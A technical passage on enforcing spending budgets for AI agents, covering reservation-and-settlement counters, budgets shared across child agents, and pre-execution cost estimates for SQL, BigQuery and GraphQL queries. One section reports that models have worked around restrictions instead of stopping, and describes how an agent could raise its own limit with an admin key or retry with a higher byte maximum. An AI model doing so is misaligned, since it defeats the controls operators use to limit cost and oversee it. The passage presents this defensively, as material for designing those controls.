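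The right choice depends on how much an interruption costs. Suppose the retailer's web shop earns $500 an hour in profit, and a cap takes it offline for six hours before somebody lifts it. The retailer loses $3,000, more than the roughly $1,600 an agent spending at the DN42 rate would have cost in that time. The cap would clearly have been worth it against the accounting agent.

A shop's cloud costs also tend to rise with its sales, so a fixed cap is most likely to shut the shop down on its busiest day, when each hour offline loses the most sales. But an agent's spending may have no connection to what it earns. The accounting agent's 15,000 calls, for example, were worth no more to the company than the first few.

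The retailer can put the agent in its own project with a hard cap, and protect the shop instead with alerts and someone on call to answer them.

Willison's default, a cap that applies unless the owner opts out, is better for new projects. They rarely have customers who would notice an interruption, and their owners may not know that they need a cap. An owner who forgets to opt out gets errors that a settings change can fix, but without a default cap the same owner may owe thousands of dollars. Switching on a cap for an established service without the owner's agreement could shut down a business that has never overspent, so providers should ask those owners to choose.

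## How can an agent's budget be enforced before each call?

A provider's spending cap can take effect late because the provider needs time to work out the bill. The retailer can act sooner if it keeps its own count of the agent's spending and checks it before every call. But agents working in parallel can still overspend. Suppose an agent with a budget of $10 has spent $9.20 and starts two child agents. If both children check the count before either call is counted, each finds $0.80 left and starts a call that costs $0.50. The total reaches $10.20, and with a hundred children doing the same it would reach $59.20.

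*Reservation and settlement* closes this gap. Before a call starts, the program sets aside the most the call could cost, and afterwards it replaces that amount with the actual cost. The first child reserves $0.50, which leaves $0.30, so the program refuses the second child's call before it costs anything. If the first call ends up costing only $0.20, $0.60 is left and the second child can try again.

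### Reserve, run, settle

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the call's largest possible cost, *r*.
2. In one indivisible step, check that *S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B* and, if so, add *r* to *R*. Otherwise refuse the call.
3. Make the call.
4. Subtract *r* from *R* and add the actual cost, *c*, to *S*.

Here *B* is the budget, *S* is how much of it finished calls have used, and *R* is how much is reserved for calls in progress. "Indivisible" means that nothing else can change the count between the comparison and the update. A single program can ensure this with a lock, and several servers can use a transaction in a shared database.

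A new reservation never takes *S* + *R* above *B*, and neither does settling a call if *c* is no larger than *r*. Total spending therefore stays within the budget no matter how many agents run at once, as long as every estimate is high enough.

The most a model call can cost is the number of input tokens times the highest input price that could apply, plus the maximum reply length times the output price. The fiftieth call in the retailer's example run has 108,000 input tokens. If the prompt cache has expired, that input costs $1.08 with Claude Fable 5.2. A reply limit of 4,000 tokens adds $0.16, so the program reserves $1.24. If the cache is intact and the reply has only 500 tokens, the call costs about 6 cents and the program releases the other $1.18.

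### Counting costs afterwards

Some software instead records each call's cost when it finishes, and refuses further calls once the total reaches the limit. liter-llm, a library for calling language models, has a "hard" limit of this kind. Its documentation calls the limit "best-effort" because simultaneous calls can together exceed it. Even a lone agent can exceed such a limit by up to the cost of one call. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) tested a monitor that added up each agent's tokens between actions. One agent had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

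Khan, who compiled the catalog of overspending incidents, tested five existing tools on a retry loop from that catalog, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of $0.02. Three of the tools limited the number of steps, and two compared spending with the budget after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's own library, Token Budgets, reserves part of the budget before each call and never overspent. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a budget of about half a cent, one of the tools that limited steps let the agent spend almost 14 times its budget. The tools that checked after each call let it spend 1.7 times its budget.

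LiteLLM, one of those two tools, is a *gateway*, a component outside the agent through which all the agent's model calls must pass. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, it now reserves each request's maximum possible cost by default, so Khan's result for an older version no longer applies.

### Three children and one budget

Khan also reproduced the race between child agents. A parent with a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, started three children at once. Each child's call cost 23 units, and the versions with reservations set aside 31 units for each call.

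| Design | Budget | Children that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | None | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last row used a shorter prompt that cost only one unit, so its spending isn't comparable with the rest.

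In the unsafe version, all three children checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending. When Khan repeated this with other budgets, the same code stayed within budgets of 69 and 100 units but exceeded budgets of 50 and 60. A developer who tests with a generous budget would therefore miss the fault.

Khan set the model's randomness to zero for these 30 runs, which made them nearly identical. They therefore count as one clear demonstration of the mechanism, not 30 independent tests. In a separate set of 160 runs with varying randomness, none went over budget, which is better evidence that reservations work.

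Khan wrote Token Budgets in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that only one part of a program owns a value at a time. A program can hand over a budget or split it into smaller ones, but can't copy it or spend it twice. Khan tried three ways of breaking these rules, and the compiler rejected each one. The compiler enforces only these rules, so keeping spending under the limit still depends on the cost estimates.

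For a single agent, the library had no advantage over a four-line Python counter with the same estimates, which also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. With several agents, a correctly locked counter did as well as the library. The library protects against a developer forgetting the lock, but only in programs written in Rust. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog uses Rust, so most companies will have to rely on a lock or a gateway.

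### Budgets for a tree of agents

Dividing a budget in advance can waste it. When Khan split 60 units equally among three child agents, each got 20, but a call had to reserve 31, so none of them could start. When the three agents shared the 60 units, one could run.

Ye and Tan reduce this waste by returning unused money to a common pool. They also hold back 10–15% of the total for coordination and unexpected costs. If the retailer's main agent has $10, it might keep $1 in the pool and give three children $3 each. When one finishes after spending $1.20, its remaining $1.80 brings the pool to $2.80, which can go to a child that needs more. If the main agent can judge how hard each child's task is, it can divide the $9 in proportion to difficulty instead of equally.

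In 50 test runs, the budgets that Ye and Tan's system gave to child agents never added up to more than the parent's. But the agent that used 56,000 tokens was one of those children, so dividing the budget correctly doesn't limit what a child uses unless each of its calls also requires a reservation.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs, which can start further programs of their own. It charges each action to the agent that took it and to every agent above it. Suppose the retailer's main agent has $10, a research agent under it has $4, and two helpers under the research agent have $3 each. If one helper spends $3, the other can spend only $1, whatever its own limit, because the research agent's $4 would then be gone. (The dollars are for illustration. Agent libOS counts things such as tokens, calls, bytes and running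 time, but not money.)

Charging each call to every level lets the helpers' limits safely add up to more than the research agent's limit, so no money has to be set aside for a helper that doesn't need it. But the fastest helper can take most of the budget. When Khan let four helpers share a pool of $0.05, total spending stopped at $0.04, but one helper completed 11 calls and another only two. A limit for each helper as well as for the group prevents this, as it does for agents that share a database.

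A reservation must also succeed at every level or at none. If the program reserved money from the helper's budget and then found that the main agent had none left, it would have to undo the helper's reservation, and an interruption halfway could leave the counts inconsistent. Agent libOS avoids partial updates by preparing each action in a single database transaction.

Copying an agent could also multiply its budget. Ten copies of an agent with $5 left could spend $50 if each copy kept the full $5. Agent libOS can save an agent's state and start a copy from it later, but it prevents this by taking the copy's budget from the current parent's.

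Updating one top-level count at every call may become slow when a thousand subagents run on many servers. The servers could instead draw small amounts of the budget in advance, as DynamoDB's request routers do with their permits. The total still can't exceed the budget, but some servers may refuse calls while others hold unused budget. Token Budgets works only within one program, and Khan describes a version for several servers but hasn't built it.

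### When nobody knows whether a call went through

Suppose the retailer's agent has reserved $0.50 for a call and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The provider may have done the work and charged for it, or it may never have received the request. If the program releases the $0.50 after each failure and retries five times, the six calls could cost $3 while its records show at most $0.50.

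Agent libOS writes down what it is about to do before it contacts the provider, so that after a crash it can tell how far it got:

| What the records show | What happens to the reservation | May the system repeat the call? |
|---|---|---|
| The request definitely never left | Released in full | Yes, with a new reservation |
| The request may have left, and usage is known | Charged at the measured amount | Not automatically |
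| The request may have left, and usage is unknown | Charged at the maximum | Not automatically |

Zhang's rule is that a timeout or missing reply never counts as evidence that nothing happened. Some providers issue a receipt that a program can look up later, and Agent libOS can use it to determine whether the action happened if someone has set up this lookup for that provider. Otherwise, the action stays marked as unknown.

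This rule protects the budget but prevents some useful work. If ten $0.50 calls get no response and the provider carried out none of them, the agent loses $5 of budget it never spent. The rule also prevents duplicate actions, such as a second 10% price rise, which may matter more to the retailer than the money.

A reservation can also get stuck if a program fails to settle it after the call finishes. LiteLLM warns that stuck reservations can make it refuse requests even when there is money left in the budget, and suggests switching reservations off as a temporary fix, but that brings back the race between simultaneous calls. Releasing old reservations automatically is risky too, because the calls they were made for may still have cost money. A safer approach is to turn an old reservation into a charge and correct it when the provider's bill arrives.

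Khan describes a similar problem with streaming, in which a provider sends a reply piece by piece. If the program cancels partway through, the final usage report may never arrive, which would leave the count too low. The program should then keep the full charge until it can check the bill.

Zhang's system counts a call and its automatic retries as one logical call. A dollar budget can do this only if each reservation covers every attempt. If a call can take up to three attempts at $0.50 each, the program has to reserve $1.50 before the first attempt or make a new reservation before each one.

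### The price of caution

A reservation has to cover an expensive outcome that usually doesn't happen. Khan's default method counts each byte of the request as a token, which normally overestimates because a token usually covers several characters. For Anthropic's models it then doubles the result, since Anthropic's own count was up to 1.88 times as high as the unadjusted estimate for requests with complicated tool descriptions. Khan compared this with two alternatives:

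| Method | Amount reserved compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Count bytes and add a margin | 4 to 6 times on average | Negligible |
| Adaptive version of the byte count | Median of 2.11 times | Negligible |
| Count tokens exactly | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

Across 5,190 calls, the default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, but the median was 2.5 times. A minority of very large overestimates therefore accounts for much of the average.

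Counting tokens exactly would add between 47 and 87 seconds to a run of 50 calls, a delay that matters for an agent answering a customer but hardly for one working overnight. An exact count of the input also doesn't show how long the model's reply will be. The near-perfect figures probably come from calls whose cost was mostly input or whose replies ran close to their limit. They wouldn't apply to the retailer's fiftieth call, for which the program reserved about 20 times the actual cost because the cache might have expired.

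Reserving more than a call will cost matters more when many calls run at once. Suppose each call costs $0.10 and reserves $0.50 from a $10 budget. A single agent has to stop when less than $0.50 remains, so it misses at most four calls it could have afforded. But if 20 subagents each have a call in progress, they reserve the entire $10. The program then refuses the next subagent's call, even though the 20 calls will cost only $2 in total.

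Letting the next subagent wait would solve most of this problem. In Khan's test with a budget of 60 units, the locked version immediately refused two subagents. Once the first subagent settled its 23 units, 37 were left, enough for another reservation of 31. Two subagents could therefore have run one after the other without any risk of exceeding the budget.

Waiting doesn't help when the money left in a budget is less than the next reservation. Khan connected Token Budgets to Rig, a Rust toolkit for agents, and gave one agent 40 small tasks and a budget of $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, an average of about $0.0018 each, and the library refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more, but the library was reserving roughly $0.0104 a task, 5.6 times the estimated actual cost, so it couldn't approve another.

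With a tighter budget, cautious enforcement can prevent all useful work. In the test that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a half-cent budget, Token Budgets never overspent because it refused the first call in every run. In separate runs without a limit, the same model finished after three steps and used only 66% of that amount. Some settings differed between the two sets, but the comparison suggests that the library refused a job the budget could have covered.

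A low limit on reply length reduces the reservation. When a request doesn't set one, LiteLLM reserves enough for a reply of the model's configured maximum length. At $40 per million tokens, a request to a model that can write 100,000 tokens requires a $4 reservation for the output alone, even if the reply usually costs $0.02. A limit of 4,000 tokens reduces this to $0.16, but cuts off any longer reply.

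The program could also reserve enough for most calls instead of enough for the largest. For its limits on tokens per minute, LiteLLM recommends an estimate that covers about 95% of replies. This makes sense for a rate limit, since going over in one minute does little harm. A spending limit enforced this way would no longer be guaranteed, because about one reply in 20 would cost more than the amount reserved for it.

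### Where the guarantee can fail

If a call costs more than the amount reserved for it, the money is already spent. elloloop's *Reservations* describes one small open-source tool that records the excess but doesn't mark the finished call as failed. This leaves less for later calls, but the total may already be over the limit.

Reasoning models are one likely cause. According to Khan, providers charge for the hidden text these models write while working out an answer, and a limit on reply length doesn't restrict that text. It can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. If Khan is right, a reservation based on reply length could be far too low, which may have happened to the customer who asked GPT-5.6 for chess moves. Khan recommends using the provider's own settings to limit reasoning, with the reservation as a second line of defence. Allowing for hidden text in the reservation can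 tie up much more money than the call uses. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such workloads.

Settlement also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated providers that report too little, using costs from 1,000 real calls and a budget of $0.02:

| Share of usage the provider reports | Sessions over budget | Average overspending |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
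| Half | 666 of 1,000 | 14% |
| A fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 138% |
| A tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354% |

Correcting the count against the actual bill after every three calls reduced average overspending in the third case from 138% to 23%. Few companies could do this, because final charges can take a day or more to appear. They could instead count the full reservation for each call against the budget, even when the call costs less. The limit would then hold even if the provider reported no usage, but the budget would run out after only a fraction of the calls it could have covered.

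Prices can change or be missing. If a provider raises its prices and nobody updates the program's price list, every reservation will be too low. The gateway described in Pangolin's *Budgets* calculates costs from a price catalogue, so a dollar budget can't count requests to models that aren't listed. LiteLLM can't reserve money for some image and audio services for the same reason, and relies instead on spending it has already recorded. It also can't estimate the full cost of a batch job, because the request only refers to a file of prompts, so it releases the reservation soon after submitting the job. A retailer that needs a hard limit should block models without prices and keep its agent from submitting batches.

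The largest gap is spending that never appears on a model bill, such as charges for rented machines or database queries. Each of these services needs its own price and reservation. Ye and Tan allow a separate limit for each resource, such as tokens, web searches, computing time and dollars, and stop the agent when it reaches any limit.

A rented machine has no maximum cost until someone sets how long it may run. The program can reserve budget for an hour at a time and try to extend the reservation before the hour ends. elloloop's tool supports this and refuses any extension that would exceed a limit. At the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour, a $500 budget would have covered the first hour but not a second. The program must be able to shut the machines down itself when an extension is refused.

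### Keeping the count out of the agent's reach

None of this works if the agent can edit the count or make calls that bypass it. Even a capable agent may track its budget poorly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between agents' ability and their awareness of their budgets.

Telling an agent how much it has left may still encourage it to use less. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem when it had budget messages, a limit of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision. It used 34,606 when it had no messages or token limit and up to six rounds. The token limit probably had little effect, since average use was far below it. The messages or the lower number of rounds must explain most of the difference, but the experiment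 can't separate their effects. The pair solved 53% of the problems in the first setup and 60% in the second, which could be due to chance or a real loss in performance.

Messages alone can't enforce a budget. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in the prompt. In October 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which its models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. An agent may do this without intending harm, because it treats a refused call as an obstacle to finishing its task.

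The agent should therefore have no way to pay for anything except through the component that tracks its spending. In Agent libOS, the program that runs the agents holds the passwords and network addresses, and the model can only choose from services that program has registered. The retailer can do much the same with a gateway that keeps the provider's key, while the agent gets a key that works only at the gateway. The agent shouldn't have the gateway's administrator key, because it could use that key to raise its own limit.

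If each key has its own budget, anyone who can create keys can spend more by creating new ones. For this reason, LiteLLM offers a limit that covers all of a user's keys. It can also set a budget for each session, which requires every call to carry a session identifier. The retailer's own software should assign the identifier, because a new identifier could come with a new budget.

A model gateway limits only the spending that passes through it. If the agent also has a login for the retailer's cloud account, it can rent machines without making another model call. The retailer has to withhold that login or route rental requests through a similar component that reserves the cost of each machine before renting it. The same applies to a database that charges for queries.

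Finally, the component's own count can be wrong. LiteLLM shares its count between servers through Redis, a data store that keeps its contents in memory. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the count may be too low, and an agent can keep spending beyond its budget until LiteLLM corrects the count. An optional setting makes LiteLLM check spending against its main database and refuse requests if it can't verify the count in either place. An outage can therefore stop the agent, but for an agent that analyses last year's coffee sales, that is usually better than an unlimited budget.

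## How well can the cost of a query be predicted before it runs?

A program can work out the most a model call could cost before making it, but the text of a database query is a much poorer guide to how much work the query will take. If the retailer's agent changes "yesterday" to "in the last five years", the query hardly gets longer, but the database may have to read about 1,800 times as many rows.

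Databases already estimate the cost of each query to choose how to run it. The retailer could use the same estimates for admission control, refusing any query whose estimate is too high. How well this works depends on how large the errors in the estimates are and which queries they affect.

### From rows to cost

An SQL query describes a result, and a part of the database called the *optimizer* chooses the steps to produce it. The optimizer compares several plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. For each step in a plan, it estimates the *cardinality*, the number of rows the step will produce. It then works out the cost of reading, comparing or sorting that many rows.

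The second calculation is fairly reliable. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) quotes Guy Lohman, who long worked on query optimization at IBM. In his experience, the cost calculation adds an error of at most 30% if the number of rows is right, but the number of rows can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Researchers usually measure such errors by the *q-error*, the larger of two ratios:

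q-error = max(estimate / truth, truth / estimate)

A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. If a step produces 1,000 rows, estimates of 100 and 10,000 both have a q-error of 10. If a limit is enforced using these estimates, the low estimate can let through a query that exceeds the limit, and the high one can block a query that would have stayed within it.

Many errors come from treating related facts as independent. Suppose 10% of the cars in a table are Hondas and 2% are Accords, and a query selects cars that are both. An optimizer that has only the two percentages multiplies them and gets 0.2%. But every Accord is a Honda, so the true share is 2% and the q-error is 10. In a table of a million cars, the optimizer estimates 2,000 rows and the query produces 20,000. The retailer's agent could cause the same error by requesting sales where the city is Lisbon and the country is Portugal.

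Related facts can also be in different tables. Leis and colleagues point out that films produced in France are much more likely than average to feature actors born in Paris. A database that joins films to actors normally has no record of this correlation.

Each join takes the previous step's rows as its input, so errors in the row estimates multiply. If the first step produces 10 times as many rows as expected, and the next two joins each produce 5 times as many rows per input row as expected, the final estimate is 250 times too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but not reliably.

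### How large the errors are

In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), Leis, Gubichev and colleagues measured these errors with the Join Order Benchmark, a new set of 113 handwritten queries on 21 tables of real film data from IMDb. Earlier benchmarks mostly used artificial data with unrelated columns and evenly spread values, so the optimizers' assumptions were roughly true. The researchers compared several database systems' estimates of the number of rows at every intermediate step with the true numbers. All the systems were often wrong by a factor of ten or more on the larger joins, and the errors grew quickly as queries became more complex.

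They then modified PostgreSQL to give its optimizer the true numbers. Most queries ran at about the same speed as before, but a substantial minority ran much faster. With its own estimates, PostgreSQL 9.4 failed to finish roughly 10% of the queries in a reasonable time.

These large errors did little harm to most queries because an optimizer only has to rank plans. If its estimates are all ten times too low, it still picks the best plan. The same estimates can be unsuitable for admission control, which compares them with a fixed limit. An error of that size would admit a query that uses ten times as much as the limit allows.

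The retailer can't fix this by multiplying every estimate by ten. In the film benchmark, optimizers increasingly underestimated the number of rows as queries joined more tables. In their 2025 retrospective, Leis and colleagues report the opposite trend on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries generated using language models. An agent's queries also come from a language model, so overestimates might be common for agents too. But the errors also depend on the data, so a correction that suits one database could make the estimates for another much worse.

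*The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds* (Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) examined queries that customers ran on Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse in February 2026. Fabric divides each query into stages and uses the estimated number and size of rows to decide how much processor capacity to give each stage. More than 99% of stages got at least as much as they needed, but one in 10,000 needed over 70 times what it received, and a few needed more than a thousand times as much. Extreme underestimates made up 0.05% of cases and accounted for 95% of the total shortfall. At Fabric's scale, this slows thousands of queries a day.

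Stoian and colleagues argue that underestimates do more harm than overestimates, because they lead the optimizer to choose plans that suit only small amounts of data. One such plan, the nested loop, can search the second table once for every row in the first, which is quick for three rows but far too slow for three million. The query may also run out of memory or have to write intermediate results to disk. An overestimate mostly wastes capacity. An underestimate that lets a resource-heavy query through admission control may also cause it to run with a slow plan and too few processors.

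### Learning from past queries

Companies can train a model on their records of past queries to predict the cost of new ones. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models with PostgreSQL's ordinary cost estimates. On film data not used in training, all seven had a lower median q-error (the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low) than PostgreSQL. But when the researchers used the models to choose the order of joins in a simplified version of the film benchmark, none did better than PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL's plans took 510 seconds in total, while those chosen with the worst learned model took 832.

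One reason was that the models did well on typical queries but could be very wrong about unusual ones. Another was that researchers usually set a timeout when they collect training data and leave out the queries that reach it. Plans with nested loops often time out when they are a bad choice, so the remaining examples mainly show nested loops working well. The retailer would have the same problem if it trained a model on its own records and left out every query its timeout had stopped. It could instead record such a query as taking at least 30 seconds.

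*Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses* (Pathak, 2026) tested a model on real queries in BigQuery, Google's hosted database for large-scale data analysis. BigQuery measures computation in slots, which are units of processor, memory and network capacity. A slot-minute is one slot used for one minute. The model's inputs included the query's text, the amount of data it would read and a score for its complexity. For example, an ordinary join added 3 points to the score, and a join that pairs every row of one table with every row of another added 5. Pathak trained the model on 749 queries from seven installations of a business system and tested it on 746 queries from two others.

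For comparison, Pathak also calculated the average error from guessing the mean for every query. All errors are in slot-minutes:

| Queries in the test | Number | Model's average error | Error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 746 | 1.17 | 5.96 |
| At least 0.01 slot-minutes | 282 | 3.10 | 4.95 |
| At least 20 slot-minutes | 22 | 19.45 | 16.48 |

The model was clearly useful overall. Part of its advantage over the guess came from correctly predicting that 464 trivial queries would use almost no resources, but it was also more accurate on the other 282. On the 22 longest queries, it did worse than the guess, and its predictions were systematically too low. These queries made up 3% of the test and accounted for about half of the model's total error.

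The last comparison is a little unfair to the model. The mean for all 746 queries was 4.5 slot-minutes. One of the long queries took about 125 and the others took at least 20 each, so a guess of 4.5 for each long query would have been wrong by more than 20 slot-minutes on average. Pathak reports an average error of 16.48, so the guess must have been much closer to the mean of the long queries, which nobody could have known in advance. The model would have been more accurate than a guess of 4.5, though perhaps not by much.

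Pathak suspects that the long queries depended on things the model couldn't see before they started, such as competition for slots and unevenly distributed data. That explanation is plausible but untested by the experiment, and the method may also be responsible. Pathak excluded queries that timed out and trained the model on the logarithm of one plus the cost, which gives extreme values less weight. If similar queries take 1 slot-minute half the time and 100 the other half, a model that minimises squared error on that scale would predict about 13, although the average is 50.5.

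For a limit, the error on those 22 queries matters more than the average error over all 746. Most queries would stay under a sensible limit with or without a prediction, so predicting them accurately prevents very little. If the retailer refuses queries predicted to take over 20 slot-minutes, and the model predicts 12 for one that takes 60, that query still runs. Lowering the limit to 10 would catch it, but a quarter of Pathak's test queries did take more than about 10 slot-minutes, and the retailer would refuse most of those too. Krompass and colleagues instead stopped a running query once it exceeded its estimate by some factor, which catches such cases without refusing the rest in advance.

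### Provable bounds on a join

A different approach is to calculate a range that must contain the true number of rows. Stoian, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Bounds Are Your Cardinality Estimates?*, explain the idea with a small join. In the retailer's terms, the agent might match a table of deliveries with a table of complaints about the same products:

| Product | Deliveries | Complaints | Rows in the join |
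|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Decaf | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Each delivery matches every complaint about its product, so espresso produces 2 × 2 rows. Now suppose the database has stored only the sorted counts for each table, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, without the products they belong to. It can't calculate the 8, but it can find the smallest and largest results that these counts allow. The smallest comes from pairing large counts with small ones, and the largest from pairing large with large:

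1 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 7

1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 9

The join therefore has between 7 and 9 rows, as long as every product appears in both tables. The database could rule out an estimate of 5 without running the query.

Storing every count would take a lot of space for a table with millions of products, so practical methods store a few summary numbers. One is the *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared counts. It is √6 for the deliveries and √14 for the complaints. Multiplying them gives 9.17, and a standard inequality guarantees that the join is no larger. The lower bound also needs the largest and smallest counts in each table. If *M* is the product of the two largest counts and *m* the product of the two smallest, the join has at least

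2 × √6 × √14 / (√(*M*/*m*) + √(*m*/*M*))

rows. Here *M* is 2 × 3 = 6 and *m* is 1, which gives 6.41. A join has a whole number of rows, so the bounds are again 7 and 9.

Stoian and colleagues use the bounds to correct an optimizer's estimates, for example by raising 5 to 7. The retailer could also use them as a gate with three outcomes:

| Most rows the retailer allows | How the bounds compare | What the gate does |
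|---|---|---|
| 10 | Even 9 rows would be allowed | Admits the query |
| 8 | 7 rows would be allowed but 9 would not | Runs the query and stops it at a ninth row |
| 6 | Even 7 rows would be too many | Refuses the query |

This gate admits a query outright only if it will stay within the limit, and refuses one only if it will exceed the limit. When the bounds don't settle the question, the query runs under a limit enforced during execution. In the example, the query produces exactly 8 rows and finishes. If the bounds are very loose, the gate leaves nearly every query to the runtime limit, so it saves little work, but still no query exceeds the limit.

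The gate has to check every step of a plan as well as the final result. A query for one average price returns a single row, but it may have to join a billion rows first.

In practice, bounds are often loose. Leis and colleagues note that ordinary estimates often come closer to the truth than provable upper bounds. Lower bounds are newer and harder to calculate. In a test on 220 GB of data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, lower bounds corrected 23.6% of Fabric's underestimates, which made some queries up to 20 times faster. The other underestimates were still above the lower bounds, so the bounds could not correct them. Using lower and upper bounds together reduced Fabric's median q-error from 16.8 to 8.8, which means a typical estimate was still wrong by a factor of almost nine.

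The lower bounds also cover only joins in which all the tables share one key. If the agent matches orders with customers by customer number, and then with products by product number, no lower bound is available for the whole join. The gate could still use the upper bound to admit such a query, but it could never refuse one with certainty.

Some versions of the method estimate how many keys two tables have in common from a compressed summary, called a sketch. Stoian and colleagues also offer a stricter version without sketches, and a gate that refuses queries outright should use that one. The gate also needs current statistics, because if the retailer imports a million new orders and the database doesn't update its counts, the true result could exceed the old upper bound.

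These bounds apply to row counts. Converting them to seconds or dollars introduces error, so a limit on running time needs some margin even when the row count is certain.

### Limiting how much data a query reads

The amount of data a query reads is easier to predict than the number of rows it produces. Under its standard pricing, BigQuery charges for the data read. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, a customer can request a *dry run*, which checks a query without running it and returns the number of bytes it would process. If the customer sets a limit called *maximum bytes billed*, BigQuery makes this estimate automatically and refuses the query, without charge, if the estimate exceeds the limit.

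This works because BigQuery normally reads all the stored data that a query refers to, however few rows match. If the agent asks for sales of Accords that are also Hondas, BigQuery reads the same columns whether 2,000 or 20,000 rows match, so the independence error doesn't affect the bill.

The same property can make exploration surprisingly expensive. If an agent adds "LIMIT 10" to a query to see only ten rows of an ordinary table, BigQuery still reads and charges for all the data the query refers to. The agent should instead use BigQuery's free preview, which the retailer could provide as a separate tool.

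In *clustered* tables, which store similar rows together, BigQuery can skip blocks of data it doesn't need. It can't tell beforehand exactly how much it will skip, so its estimate is an upper bound. If the retailer sets a maximum of 10 GB, BigQuery may refuse a query it estimates at 40 GB but that would have read only 2 GB. A retailer that has clustered its tables to save money may therefore have to set a higher maximum than it would like.

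The cap on bytes doesn't limit computation. Suppose one query matches a million orders with 10,000 products by product number, and another pairs every order with every product. Both read the same two tables, so the cap would allow both or block both, but the first produces a million rows and the second 10 billion. Under BigQuery's other pricing model, customers pay for slots, so the second query could cost far more. The retailer would then need to cap the number of slots available to the agent and set a timeout.

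The maximum also applies to each query separately. With a maximum of 10 GB, 50 queries could read 500 GB. Google Cloud recommends a daily quota for each user or project to limit the total.

Whoever submits the query chooses the maximum. When BigQuery rejects a query for exceeding it, the error message includes the number of bytes the maximum would have to allow. A person can use this to correct a maximum that is too low, but an agent that controls the maximum could raise it and try again. The retailer's own tool should therefore submit the queries and set the maximum.

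### Limiting the size of every list

GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, makes it possible to bound the size of a reply as well. Many services let a GraphQL request say how many items it wants from each list. An agent might ask for 10 shops, 20 orders from each shop and 5 products from each order. The reply can then contain at most

10 × (1 + 20 × (1 + 5)) = 1,210

objects. These are 10 shops, 200 orders and 1,000 products.

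*A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (Cha, Davis and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this calculation and proves that the result is never too low, provided that the service respects the limits on its lists. The method also counts the function calls the server must make. In the example, one call fetches the shops, 10 fetch their orders and 200 fetch the products, for a total of 211. A request for many small lists can therefore require much more work from the server than the size of its reply suggests.

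A short request can return a very large result. Cha and colleagues describe a request to GitHub for the first 100 issues in a project, then for the project each issue belongs to, then for the first 100 issues in that project. Two rounds of this can return up to 20,202 objects, and each further round multiplies the total by about 100. Limiting the length of requests would do little to prevent such large results.

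The researchers tested their method on 10,000 randomly generated requests to GitHub and Yelp, a review site for local businesses. The calculated bound was never below the true size of the reply. For GitHub, the median overestimate was 19%. For Yelp, only 30% of the bounds were within 50% of the true size, because many lists contained fewer items than the request allowed. A gate based on these bounds would have refused some Yelp requests that would have returned very little. The test left out requests with an estimated complexity above 1,000, to avoid overloading the two services, and larger requests tended to have looser bounds. The calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

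Seemingly minor details can break the guarantee. Two existing programs for the same task gave numbers that were too low for about 64% of the GitHub requests. They counted a list with no stated limit as a single object, so a list of 50 items inside another list of 50 would count as 1 instead of 2,500. GitHub's own check had a similar flaw and accepted a very large request from the researchers, which ran until a time limit stopped it. GitHub has since corrected the check. A calculation made in advance also cannot account for a server that returns more than the request asked for. The researchers found that Yelp ignored the stated limit on two of its lists, which Yelp confirmed was a bug.

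The retailer could give its agent a GraphQL service instead of direct access to SQL. It would then know the maximum size of the reply to each request and could reserve budget for it. But the agent could make only the requests that the service's designers had planned for. To compare average sales in two cities, it might have to download thousands of orders and calculate the averages itself. If the designers add a function that returns the average, the reply contains one number, so the simplest form of the calculation counts almost no work for the request, even if the server reads five years of sales to answer it. Cha and colleagues let the service's owner assign more weight to functions that require more work, so the limit on server work is only as accurate as those weights.

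### Showing the estimate to the agent

An imperfect estimate may still help an agent choose a better query. In *BAP-SQL*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can request estimates for a query before running it. The estimates give a typical value and a high value for the number of rows, the length of the result and the amount of database work. The agent can then run the query, write a different one or give up. The system refuses queries whose estimates are clearly too high, and separate limits stop any query that exceeds its allowance while running.

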